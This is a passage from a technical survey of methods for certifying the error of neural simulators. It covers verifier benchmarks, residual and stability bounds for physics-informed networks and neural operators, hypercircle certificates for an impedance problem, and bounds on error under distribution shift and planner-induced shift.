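They also compared the six proofs with every move that the game program allows within the budget. Five held for the real game, including the two repaired ones, although some needed additions to cover moves that the rules had left out. The sixth failed, even though it came from a run with the right minimum, 19. Its rules let the block collect fuel where the game does not, and missed a refund, so a correct minimum does not guarantee correct rules. This comparison was possible because the game program completely describes the game's world, and no such description exists for a robot's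 surroundings.

Explicit rules make errors easier to find, but a neural network has no named rules to list. Pan and colleagues planted a wrong rule in a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move that the model mispredicted. On the first level, Claude succeeded in 29 of 42 runs when it had a list of the rules used in the proof, and in 16 of 42 without the list. On the second level, it succeeded in 3 of 21 runs with the list and 1 of 21 without it.

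### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2026 competition indicates the current size limits. A question counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample. These are the results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch-and-bound.

| Test | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned quadrotor and controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
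| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but their attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU. The size of the input region also matters. For the transformers, the verifier checks whether the predicted label can change when each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, which is far too little to produce a new scene.

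The image generators are closer to a video world model. Each one takes a distance and four random numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The tools check whether this estimate stays close to the requested distance over small ranges of the five inputs. Both networks are learned, so a proof shows that they agree with each other, but not that the image matches what a real camera would record.

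The verifiers can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 tools for at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, including α,β-CROWN once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 questions in the transformer test. The test's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so it is poorly suited to exposing false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounded numbers. In the long term, the organisers want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

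For a simulator that predicts images, the number of inputs is the main obstacle to covering a large region. Halving every dimension once gives 128 boxes for the seven-input spacecraft, but 2^12,288 (about 10^3,699) for a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels. Some researchers therefore verify camera-based controllers through an image generator with only a few inputs, so the proof's conclusion also depends on the generator's accuracy.

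## Checking predictions against known equations

An engineer who knows a system's governing equations can substitute a simulator's prediction into them and calculate the residual, which measures how far the prediction is from satisfying them. A stability constant, derived from the equations, converts a bound on the residual into a bound on the prediction's error. Neither step uses the true solution or the training data, so the error bound is valid for any input. Numerical analysts call it an a posteriori bound because they calculate it after the prediction.

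### From a residual to an error

The pendulum model that learned a straight line gives an angular acceleration of −9.81 × π ≈ −30.8 radians per second squared at the upright position, where the formula −9.81 sin θ gives zero, so the size of the residual there is 30.8. Over a step of 0.01 seconds, this residual accounts for the whole one-step error of 0.31 radians per second. The calculation doesn't require a recording of an upright pendulum.

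The conversion takes more work when a network predicts a whole curve or field at once. A standard example is Poisson's equation in one dimension,

−u″(x) = a(x) for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0.

It describes, among other things, how far a stretched string moves under a load a. Suppose a network predicts the shape û. Let ε_r be a limit on the size of the residual r = −û″ − a at every point, and let δ_b be a limit on the error at the two ends. The error e = û − u then satisfies −e″ = r, and four steps bound it:

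1. Take the curve φ(x) = x(1 − x)/2, for which −φ″ = 1. It is zero at both ends and reaches its maximum, 1/8, in the middle.
2. Form the two functions δ_b + ε_r·φ + e and δ_b + ε_r·φ − e. Neither is negative at the ends, because the error there is at most δ_b.
3. Their second derivatives are −ε_r − r and −ε_r + r, which are never positive, so neither curve ever bends upwards. Such a curve cannot dip below zero between two ends that are at or above zero.
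4. Therefore |e(x)| ≤ ε_r·φ(x) + δ_b ≤ ε_r/8 + δ_b everywhere.

The stability constant is 1/8. The residual acts like an extra load on the string, and one of at most ε_r can move the string by at most ε_r/8.

### Errors that grow with time

For systems that evolve in time, Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, proved a bound of this kind. The system follows a known equation dx/dt = f(t, x), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state, and a network predicts the trajectory x̂(t). If the residual dx̂/dt − f(t, x̂) has size at most δ(t), then

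‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ e^{Lt}‖x̂(0) − x(0)‖ + ∫₀ᵗ e^{L(t−s)} δ(s) ds.

This is the rollout formula in continuous time. The residual adds new error at each moment, and the system amplifies the old error. In practice, the user can calculate δ along the predicted trajectory, wherever it goes, whereas the rollout formula required a value of ε at states that nobody had recorded.

The growth factor can still overestimate how fast errors grow. In their simplest example, dx/dt = −2x, errors shrink, but the formula treats them as growing because L is 2. With a constant residual δ, it gives an error bound of 26.8δ at time 2. For linear systems, Hillebrecht and Unger prove a version that uses the system's actual growth rate, here −2, which lowers the bound to 0.49δ.

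They also tested a pendulum balanced on a moving cart. Training used 50 data points and penalised the residual at 10,000 others. The network then predicted 50 short intervals, each from a known starting state, and the bound exceeded the error throughout. Most of the bound came from the network's failure to reproduce the starting state exactly. For systems with a large L, they suggest restarting from new observations before the bound grows too large. They estimated L from sampled points, which can give too low a value and invalidate the bound. Their 2022 follow-up paper, also titled *Certified machine learning*, extends the approach to partial differential equations, which involve rates of change in space as well as time.

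### The residual between sample points

Many of these studies use physics-informed networks. Such a network takes a position and a time and outputs the solution's value there, and training reduces the residual at a large set of sample points. A low residual at those points does not limit the residual anywhere else. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which the equation is u(x) = 0. A function that is zero at every sample point but rises to 1 in each gap has zero residual at those points and a largest error of 1. Adding more points doesn't reduce this error if the function becomes steeper and still reaches 1 between them.

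Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, close these gaps with ∂-CROWN, which extends the bound propagation of CROWN to a network's derivatives. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, has the residual

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − ν·∂²u/∂x²,

where ν is the viscosity. ∂-CROWN computes guaranteed ranges for u and each derivative, combines them into a range for the residual, and splits the domain where the range is loosest. It also bounds the errors in the starting and boundary conditions.

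One test of ∂-CROWN shows why sampling is risky. It used an existing network meant to solve an equation for the spread of contaminants in groundwater. The largest squared residual was 0.0011 in 10,000 random samples but 21.09 in a million, because the smaller sample missed the region where the network fails. ∂-CROWN proved that the squared residual never exceeds 21.34. The proof took about 28 days on a laptop, whereas a conventional solver needs about a minute for this equation.

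Eiras and colleagues bound the residual but not the error of the solution. Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the error, by multiplying the residual bound by a stability constant for each equation they study. For a two-dimensional Poisson problem, the certified residual bound was 0.0321 and the constant was again 1/8, so the error could be at most 0.0040, and the measured error was 0.0018. On this problem and three others (a wave, an elastic solid and a model of separating alloys), the certified error bound was between 1.5 and 2.2 times the measured error.

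The bounds were much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, even over one unit of time. Increasing a parameter from 1 to 5, which makes the oscillator's motion more abrupt, raised the bound on the less certain variable from 0.017 to 0.23. The measured error rose only from 0.0003 to 0.0012.

### Neural operators

A physics-informed network usually solves one equation for one set of conditions. A neural operator is closer to a simulator because it takes a function, such as the load on a string, and outputs another, such as the string's shape. A user can therefore give it a load unlike any in the training data. In the most common type, the Fourier neural operator, each layer adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up its input.

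In practice these operators run on a grid, and ordinary verifiers cover only the grid points. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) give an example of two inputs that differ by a wave that is zero at all eight grid points and rises to 0.2 between them. The inputs are identical on the grid, so a verifier that works there cannot distinguish them, although the continuous operator's outputs differ by 0.1 everywhere.

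The method treats each layer as an integral over the whole domain, approximates the integral by a sum, and adds a proven limit on the approximation error. It then propagates ranges for the field and its derivatives across small cells that fill the domain, so the resulting limit on the residual holds at every point.

For the Poisson equation above, they used the load sin 2πx + ½cos 4πx. The residual was at most 0.1105 and the error at the ends at most 0.002424, so the error anywhere is at most

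0.1105 × 1/8 + 0.002424 ≈ 0.0162.

The true error was 0.0031, about a fifth of the bound. The solution never exceeds about 0.032 in size, so the bound is about half the peak and the true error about a tenth of it. The bound is still informative. Without the network, the equation limits the solution's size only to about 0.19, because predicting zero everywhere leaves a residual of up to 1.5.

The whole calculation took 29 seconds on one graphics processor. The load combined waves of the kind used in training, so the example does not test how the bound widens outside the training data. The bound is still valid for loads unlike those in training.

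### When a small residual allows a large error

The certified error was much further from the true error for the other equations that Hsiang and colleagues tested.

| Equation | Certified residual | Certified error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 |
| Burgers (root mean square) | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.0024 |
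| Helmholtz | 0.28 | 18 | 0.0007 |

The most accurate prediction, for the Helmholtz equation, has the worst error bound. The equation, −u″ − κ²u = a, describes steady vibration at a fixed frequency. Close to a resonance, a small force causes a large response, and Hsiang and colleagues deliberately set κ² only 0.02 below the resonant value (8π)².

Suppose the prediction contains a false wave A·cos 8πx. Substituting it into the equation changes the residual by

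((8π)² − κ²)·A·cos 8πx = 0.02·A·cos 8πx.

An error in the form of a wave of amplitude 14 would add only 0.28 to the residual, which is the certified limit. The stability constant has to allow for such errors, so it is about 64, compared with 1/8 for Poisson's equation. Multiplying 64 by 0.283 gives the error bound of 18. The network's actual residual contains almost none of this wave, but the bound depends only on the residual's size, not its shape. Computing the residual more precisely would not help. To guarantee an error of at most 0.001 here, the residual would have to be below about 0.000016.

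For Burgers' equation, errors can grow where the predicted flow slows down in the direction of travel. Hsiang and colleagues use the prediction to calculate a limit on this growth in each of 1,024 time intervals. Multiplied together, these limits give a factor of about 105 for the whole period.

### A chaotic rollout

Hsiang and colleagues trained a neural operator on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time, and fed the operator its own outputs for 25 steps of 0.1 time units. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped from about 10 to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11. The upper and lower limits on the residual stayed close together, so the prediction had failed, not the verifier. The predicted field was still moderate in size, but it had developed sharp features, which the equation's fourth derivative magnifies.

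The residual was thus enough to detect the failed rollout without a reference simulation. This check does not have to recognise unfamiliar inputs, so it avoids the obstacles to learning such a detector from training examples. But a small residual does not guarantee a small error here. The stability estimate for this equation contains a growth factor of at least e^{25t}, which is about 485 million at time 0.8, the end of the eighth step. A starting error of one billionth could then grow to about 0.5, and a constant residual of size 1 could produce an error of about 19 million.

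This estimate may be far too pessimistic, because it uses the fastest possible error growth at every moment. A sharper estimate would still grow exponentially over time, because the system is chaotic.

### What could be certified for a weather model

Hsiang and colleagues also applied their method to a spherical Fourier neural operator with 572.5 million parameters, which forecasts 73 atmospheric variables six hours ahead. The model learned from weather records, and no closed-form equation covers all its variables, so there is none from which to compute a residual. Like many neural simulators, it also outputs only the state at the end of each time step, but computing the residual of a time-dependent equation requires the predicted rate of change during the step.

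They did not bound the effect of input errors either, because such bounds loosen exponentially over the model's eight layers. Instead, they bounded the output for one fixed input. They proved that the highest temperature the model predicts anywhere in a region around California for the afternoon of 15 July 2023 is at most 47.240 °C. The highest value at the grid points was 47.194 °C. The calculation took 3.64 hours. The bound also covers the places between grid points, but to prove it they had to fill in the gridded input data with a smooth function, and the proof applies to that function.

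Like other proofs about a trained network, the result does not limit how far the forecast was from the real temperature.

### A certificate made of two fields

*Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) avoids a separate stability constant by requiring two predicted fields instead of one. The test problem comes from a heart treatment that destroys tissue with electric pulses. An electrode touches heart muscle under blood, and the aim is to calculate the electrical impedance, which is about 94 ohms in the reference case. The solver or network must output an electric potential that exactly matches the prescribed values at the electrode and the ground, and a current that exactly conserves charge.

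Each field bounds the impedance Z from one side. Among all potentials with the right boundary values, the true one dissipates the least power. At 1 volt that power is 1/Z, so a wrong potential overestimates the power and underestimates the impedance. For example, a 1-ohm and a 3-ohm resistor in series have an impedance of 4 ohms. If a network predicts 0.5 volts at the point between them, the computed power is 0.5²/1 + 0.5²/3 = 0.333 watts instead of 0.25, so the lower bound on the impedance is 3 ohms.

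Similarly, among all currents that conserve charge, the true one dissipates the least power. At a total current of 1 ampere, that power equals Z, so a wrong current that conserves charge gives an upper bound on Z. The same resistors in parallel have an impedance of 0.75 ohms, and a prediction that splits the current evenly gives 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 3 = 1 ohm.

In the true solution, the two fields match because the potential determines the current. The size of the mismatch between the predicted fields, η, therefore measures their error, and a classical result, the hypercircle theorem, uses η to bound that error.

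A separate program, the checker, reads only the two fields and a written specification of the physics. It verifies the boundary values and the conservation of charge, then calculates the bounds with guaranteed limits on rounding error. Hsiang and colleagues leave rounding error to future work, and their method needs the network's weights. The checker needs neither the weights nor the solver's code, so it can also check results from conventional software. For FEniCSx, a widely used package, it calculated an impedance interval less than two millionths of an ohm wide. For the networks, Dovelos mostly used a faster version of the checker, which takes 4 to 15 per cent of the time a conventional solver needs to compute both fields.

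The result requires the current to conserve charge exactly. A related bound, the functional majorant, allows a current that violates conservation, but adds the violation, multiplied by a constant, to the bound. Dovelos tried it with the method of constructing the current that needs the least computation. Even for the conventional solver's accurate solution, the added term was about 3,100, compared with a field of size 0.10, and almost all of it came from two cells one nanometre wide.

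### Inside and outside the training range

Dovelos trained two small networks to produce both fields. Each network outputs the weights for a few patterns extracted from the training solutions. Every pattern conserves charge, so any weighted sum of the patterns does too. One network takes as input the ratio of the blood's conductivity to the tissue's, and its 17 training solutions cover ratios from 1.7 to 3.75. The other also takes the electrode's length, and its 64 training solutions cover lengths from 2.5 to 3.5 millimetres. The tests outside these ranges used ratios as low as 0.7 and as high as 10, and lengths of 2 and 4 millimetres.

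| Network's inputs | Tests | Width of certified interval | Actual error | Conformal intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 6 inside | At most 0.0021% | At most 0.00012% | 5 |
| Ratio | 6 outside | 0.8 to 15% | 0.026 to 1.3% | 0 |
| Ratio and length | 12 inside | At most 0.0019% | At most 0.00024% | 12 |
| Ratio and length | 8 outside | 0.27 to 25% | 0.014 to 2.8% | 0 |

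All 32 certified intervals contained the true impedance, both inside and outside the training range, as the theorem requires. Outside the range, the predicted fields were less accurate and the intervals were hundreds to millions of times wider, so an engineer would know to run a conventional solver instead.

The last column shows conformal intervals, which Dovelos sized from errors on held-out examples in the training range so that 90 per cent should contain the true value. Inside that range, they were about as narrow as the certified intervals and nearly always contained the true value. In the 14 tests outside it, none did, because the errors were at least nine times the intervals' half-width.

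The first network also predicted the impedance directly, as a single number. This number was wrong by 19 to 140 per cent outside the training range, and the checker refuted it in all 12 tests, both inside and outside that range. The impedance calculated from the predicted potential was far more accurate.

Bounds on local detail were weaker than those on the impedance. Dovelos divided the tissue into rings 0.25 millimetres wide and asked which ones the pulse would destroy. Inside the training range, the second network's certificates bracketed the depth of the destroyed region in 6 of 12 tests. Outside that range, they could not establish whether the rings would be destroyed. The bound for each ring uses the mismatch η over the whole domain, so an error far from a ring also widens its bound.

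### Why the Fourier neural operators received useless bounds

Dovelos also tested Fourier neural operators on the same problem. Their certified intervals were valid but too wide to be useful. One operator predicted the potential on a uniform grid with a spacing of 0.2 millimetres, and a separate program transferred it to the checker's grid and supplied the current. The lower bounds on the impedance were all below 0.2 ohms, while the true values were 30 to 264 ohms. The main problem was the uniform grid, which was too coarse to capture how sharply the electric field changes at the electrode's edge. The reference solution sampled on the same grid did no better than the network.

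Another operator worked directly on the checker's grid, which has cells as thin as one nanometre near the electrode's corners. In a typical test, the operator's median error was 0.36 millivolts on a potential of 1 volt, and its largest error was 9 millivolts. Yet the certified intervals were at least a thousand times as wide as the impedance.

The cause is that power depends on the square of the potential's slope. If the errors on the two sides of a one-nanometre cell differ by 0.1 millivolts, the prediction contains a false electric field of

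0.0001 V / 0.000000001 m = 100,000 V/m.

The grid has more than 9,000 cells thinner than 10 nanometres, and a network that predicts each grid value separately makes such errors in many of them. The small networks avoid these errors because their patterns come from a conventional solver and are already smooth across the thin cells.

Dovelos tried two ways to narrow the intervals. Retraining the operator to reduce the error in energy narrowed them about tenfold, to between 110 and 220 times the impedance. Replacing the original operator's output with the closest combination of 12 solver patterns narrowed them to between 0.16 and 4 times the impedance. Neither set of intervals is narrow enough to be informative. Dovelos had not tuned the operators, so a better one may exist, but the problem is general because a residual also contains derivatives, and a prediction with small errors at every point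 can still have large errors in its slopes.

### Errors in the equation

The checker compares a prediction with a written specification, so it can detect a solver that solves the wrong equation. Dovelos made five faulty versions of a correct conventional solver, each with a one-line mistake. Engineers normally test such a program by refining its grid and checking whether the answers converge. All five versions passed this test, but the checker caught them all. One version treated a grounded boundary as insulated. This changed the impedance by only 0.2 per cent, but the potential at that boundary did not match the prescribed values. Another version swapped the conductivities of blood and tissue and reported 136.7 ohms, well above the upper end of its certified interval, 93.98 ohms.

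Language models wrote three more solvers for the same specification. The checker certified one solver's result to within 0.1 per cent, and another solver crashed. The third converged smoothly to an impedance more than a million times too small, but the certified interval was far too wide to support that answer.

This check would not detect a mistake in the specification itself. If the tissue's real conductivity differs from the specified one, the certified interval can be very narrow and still exclude the impedance a doctor would measure. A pendulum model that has learned −9.81 sin θ perfectly has no residual in the gravity equation, so its certified error is zero even if the real pendulum has the hidden spring.

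The two-field method also applies to a narrower range of problems than residuals do. It requires a linear, steady equation whose solution minimises energy. Dovelos expects similar certificates for tissue whose conductivity rises with the electric field, because the energy principle still holds there. A rollout changes with time, so bounding its error against an equation still requires a stability estimate and the associated growth factors. Camera frames usually have no governing equation to substitute a prediction into, because the pixels also depend on lighting, surfaces and objects that nobody has described.

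## Bounds on average error when the shift is limited

Even without a governing equation, a user may know that the conditions of use will differ only slightly from the training conditions. If the user can put a numerical limit on that difference, they can bound the simulator's average error, but not the error of any single prediction.

Let P be the distribution of states and actions in training, and Q their distribution in use. Held-out examples give the mean error under P. Under covariate shift, the model's error e(x) at each state-action pair x stays the same, and only the frequency of each x changes.

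### Two bounds for a known distance

Suppose e(x) always lies between 0 and M, and let A be the set of cases that are more frequent under Q than under P. The mean error rises most if e equals M throughout A and 0 elsewhere. The extra probability of A, Q(A) − P(A), is the total variation distance, so

mean error under Q ≤ mean error under P + M·TV(P, Q).

If the mean error is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the distance is 0.1, the mean error after the shift is therefore at most 0.12. It reaches this limit if new cases with an error of 1 replace a tenth of the old cases, and the model had predicted that tenth perfectly. If P and Q have disjoint supports, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

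The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q) also takes into account how far the cases have moved. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn P into Q:

W(P, Q) = min over γ of the mean of ‖x − y‖,

where γ is any way of pairing cases x from P with cases y from Q. If e has Lipschitz constant Lₑ, the errors at x and y differ by at most Lₑ·‖x − y‖. Averaging over the best pairing gives

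mean error under Q ≤ mean error under P + Lₑ·W(P, Q).

Suppose the straight-line pendulum model was trained on angles spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 radians and is used to make predictions between 0.6 and 1.6 radians. No angle occurs in both ranges, so the total variation distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance is 1.1, because every angle moves by 1.1 radians. The mean training error is about 0.0005 radians per second and Lₑ is 0.196, so the mean error in use is at most about 0.22 radians per second. The true mean is 0.024. The bound is still informative when the ranges don't overlap, but only because Lₑ came from knowledge of gravity.

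### A divergence measured through the model class

Total variation counts every change in the inputs, even a new wall colour that doesn't affect the dynamics. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) uses a divergence that counts only changes that matter for a chosen class of models. Their theorem covers yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a pushed block will tip over.

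For two models h and h′ in the class, compare how often they disagree under P and under Q. The divergence d is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of models. Every model h in the class then satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + d/2 + λ,

where err is the error rate and λ is the smallest value of err_P(h*) + err_Q(h*) that any single model h* achieves. The proof takes three steps:

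1. Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong or the two models disagree. So err_Q(h) is at most err_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 above their rate of disagreement under P.
3. When h and h* disagree under P, one of them is wrong, so this happens at a rate of at most err_P(h) + err_P(h*).

For example, if the training error is 0.02, d/2 is 0.05 and λ is 0.03, the error rate in use is at most 0.10. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the approach to other measures of error, which are needed for a simulator with continuous outputs.

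Suppose the class contains pendulum models that use a straight line for the restoring force and others that use the sine. Their predictions are nearly the same for small swings but differ at the top, so d is large if the pendulum is often upright when the simulator is used. The term λ is small if some model in the class is accurate both for small swings and at the top. A hidden spring would make λ large if no model in the class includes one.

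A user can estimate d without knowing any outcomes under Q by training a classifier to tell whether an input came from P or Q. But this gives a lower limit on d, and the bound requires an upper limit, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers. The theorem also adds a term for finite samples. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 80 billion inputs from each distribution.

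Estimating λ is harder still, because err_Q(h*) depends on outcomes under Q. A user with enough of those outcomes could measure err_Q(h) and would not need the bound. In a test on Amazon reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible. Their estimate of the divergence correlated with how much accuracy a classifier lost on a new product category, but for some categories it was too large to give a useful numerical bound.

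*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version of the bound that replaces λ with the error that one domain's true law makes in the other. It requires both laws to be close to some model in the class. Checking this also requires outcomes from Q.

### What no algorithm can do without outcomes from the new conditions

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a training algorithm cannot, in general, avoid the need for both d and λ to be small by studying the new inputs. The algorithm receives inputs with outcomes from P and inputs alone from Q. Even if the law is unchanged, a small d alone or a small λ alone does not guarantee success. In either case, for any algorithm and any amount of data, some law makes the error rate at least one half with probability at least one half. The proof compares two laws that produce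 identical data, as in the two-system argument.

In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a line. Training inputs are at odd multiples of a tiny spacing and all have outcome 0, while inputs in use are at even multiples and all have outcome 1. Each model predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Any interval contains almost the same share of the training inputs as of the inputs in use, so d is close to zero. Yet a model that is perfect in training is wrong on almost every input in use. The law is technically unchanged because no input occurs in both sets. Camera frames raise the same difficulty because two recordings rarely contain an identical frame.

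Reweighting the training examples to resemble Q can also backfire. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with outcomes of 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere, while inputs in use lie between 0.9 and 1. The model predicts 1 below a threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold for the training data is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every input in use. Reweighting lowers the error rate in use from 100 per cent to zero if the outcomes there are 1, as in training, but raises it from zero to 100 per cent if they are 0. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases because it receives the same data in both.

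Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of samples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Training an encoder to make the two distributions look alike does not guarantee a low error in use either. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which the encoded distributions match and the training error is low, but the error in use is not. In the extreme case, an encoder that maps every frame to the same number makes d zero, but no model can predict anything from that number.

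### A certificate for black-box models

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid both the model class and the Lipschitz constant. They need only an upper limit on the error and its mean and variance on held-out data from P, so the model can be of any kind and size. They measure the shift by the Hellinger distance H, where

H² = ½∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

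and p and q are the probability densities of P and Q. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for disjoint supports.

The proof treats √p and √q as vectors of length 1. The cosine of the angle φ between them is 1 − H², so limiting H limits how far the vector can turn. If the error rate under P is sin²α, their bound simplifies to

err_Q ≤ sin²(α + φ),

as long as α + φ is at most 90 degrees.

The table applies this formula to a model with a 2 per cent error rate under P. For comparison, it also lists the share of wholly new cases that would produce each distance if mixed into otherwise unchanged data, and the total variation bound for that mixture.

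| Hellinger distance | Share of wholly new cases | Hellinger bound on the error rate | Total variation bound for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.8% | 17% | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 58% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 74% | 85% | 76% |

Total variation gives a smaller upper bound than Hellinger distance for this kind of shift. But other shifts with a Hellinger distance of 0.1 have a total variation distance of up to 0.14. At that distance, the total variation bound on the error rate is 16 per cent, about twice the Hellinger bound.

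Weber and colleagues computed certificates that hold with 99 per cent confidence for large classifiers of images (ImageNet and CIFAR-10) and text (Yelp reviews and SNLI sentence pairs). They describe the ImageNet certificate as the first non-vacuous one at that scale. When they randomly changed the mix of categories in CIFAR-10 and Yelp 100,000 times, the certificates held, with a clear gap between them and the measured error rates.

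The certificate was tighter in a test with coloured digits. In training, 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, so the classifier learned to rely on colour. The test data also included digits with the colours swapped. For a classifier with no training error, the formula gives a bound equal to the share of swapped digits, which is the true error rate if the classifier gets all of them wrong.

These tests involve classifiers, but the formula also applies to a simulator if the user counts a prediction as wrong whenever its error exceeds a tolerance. The result then limits how often the error exceeds the tolerance, but not by how much.

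### Who supplies the distance

An operator can sometimes limit the total variation distance through rules of use. If at most 5 per cent of a vehicle's frames come from new conditions, and the rest have the same distribution as in training, the distance is at most 0.05. The operator has to enforce both requirements.

Recent extensions to control also need a limit on the shift. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) bounds how a controller trained on finite data performs after a Wasserstein shift, with a penalty that depends on the Lipschitz constant of the controller's cost. *SPiDR* (2025) bounds the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real dynamics by the spread among simulated transitions plus a term for mismatch that the simulations do not capture. Using this bound requires knowing how large that mismatch is.

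Estimating the distance from samples is difficult. Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance "largely an open problem", and Ben-David and colleagues note that finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not give an accurate estimate of total variation. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) proves that every estimator of the Wasserstein distance has an average error of about n^(−1/d) for some pair of distributions, where n is the number of samples and d is now the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million samples give an error of 0.01 in three dimensions, 0.32 in 12 and 0.999 in the 12,288 dimensions of a small colour frame.

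The usual estimate is the distance between the two samples. According to *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022), its square is too high on average, so an error bound that uses it tends to be safe. But in high dimensions the excess can make the bound useless, even if P and Q are identical. Projecting or smoothing the distributions speeds up estimation but measures a different distance.

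Niles-Weed and Rigollet obtain a much faster convergence rate when the distributions differ only within a low-dimensional subspace. But their estimator requires a lot of computation, and they give evidence that no efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate.

Estimating the distance is often unnecessary for a simulator, because a recording of consecutive states under Q already contains the outcomes needed to measure the mean error directly. The estimate is mainly useful for inputs without outcomes, such as plans that a planner considers but never carries out.

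### When the planner causes the shift

A planner that searches with the simulator determines Q itself. Suppose it draws 100 candidate plans, and the model wrongly predicts a perfect outcome for 2 per cent of such plans and predicts the rest correctly. If a wrong prediction has an error of 1 and a correct one has an error of 0, the mean error over the candidates is 0.02. But 87 per cent of searches include at least one wrongly predicted plan. If no other plan has as good a predicted outcome, the planner chooses a wrongly predicted plan in all of those searches, so the mean error of the chosen plan is 0.87. Choosing the plan with the best predicted outcome therefore shifts the distribution by a total variation distance of at least 0.85, even though every candidate came from the original distribution.

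Even a constant error misleads a planner. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a fixed offset made up 43 to 79 per cent of a model's error on an object-pushing task. The planner stopped where the model predicted it had reached the goal, so the true state was off by that offset.

Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, reduce the shift at the start of the search. Planners commonly draw their first candidates from a Gaussian distribution, but recorded actions are far more structured. For a four-legged robot, a Gaussian candidate is a series of unrelated twitches. *Skill-JEPA* trains a network to translate short action sequences into codes, called skills, and pushes the distribution of these codes towards the planner's Gaussian. For each state, the method satisfies

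mean error on the first candidates ≤ mean error on the training skills + B·√(KL/2),

where B is the largest possible error and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. This is the total variation bound, because the distance is at most √(KL/2).

Without the push towards the Gaussian, KL was between 3.5 and 12.6 for skills pooled over all states, which would make the bound vacuous. With it, KL was below 0.001, so the penalty was at most 0.022·B. But the theorem uses the divergence at each state, which can be larger than the pooled value. In the experiments, average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42 per cent with raw actions to 62 per cent with skills.

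The bound covers only one prediction step and the first candidates. The distribution changes again once the planner refines its search. On a task of moving between two rooms, choosing the best of the first candidates succeeded in 94 per cent of trials, compared with 69 per cent after repeated refinement.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, bound the error in the total reward that a model predicts for a policy. They average the model's error over the states that the policy visits in the real system, so a low error on another policy's states is not enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them exactly. If the predicted and true distributions of the next state are never more than η apart in total variation, the total over T steps is off by at most

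½T(T − 1)η.

With η = 0.01, the bound is about 12 out of a possible 50 after 50 steps, and 199 out of 200 after 200 steps. It also requires a model that predicts probabilities, because a single predicted state has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth unless it is exactly right. An error that large can be harmless if it affects only details that never influence the reward, while a tiny error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions.

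For systems with finitely many states, Zhu and colleagues also give a certificate that stays valid whatever the planner chooses later. It requires testing every action in every state, so the planner cannot leave the data. With 1,000 states and four actions, estimating each distribution of next states to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 141,000 trials per state-action pair, or 565 million in total. Such exhaustive testing is impossible for a system observed through a camera.

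## Statistical guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction draws a region around each prediction, sized so that the true outcome falls inside with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The region indicates how far off the next prediction may be, which a bound on the average error does not. The method needs calibration data, which are cases with known outcomes that the network did not train on. These cases have to resemble the ones in which the simulator will run. The governing equations, a Lipschitz constant and the network weights are not needed.

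### A radius from 99 errors

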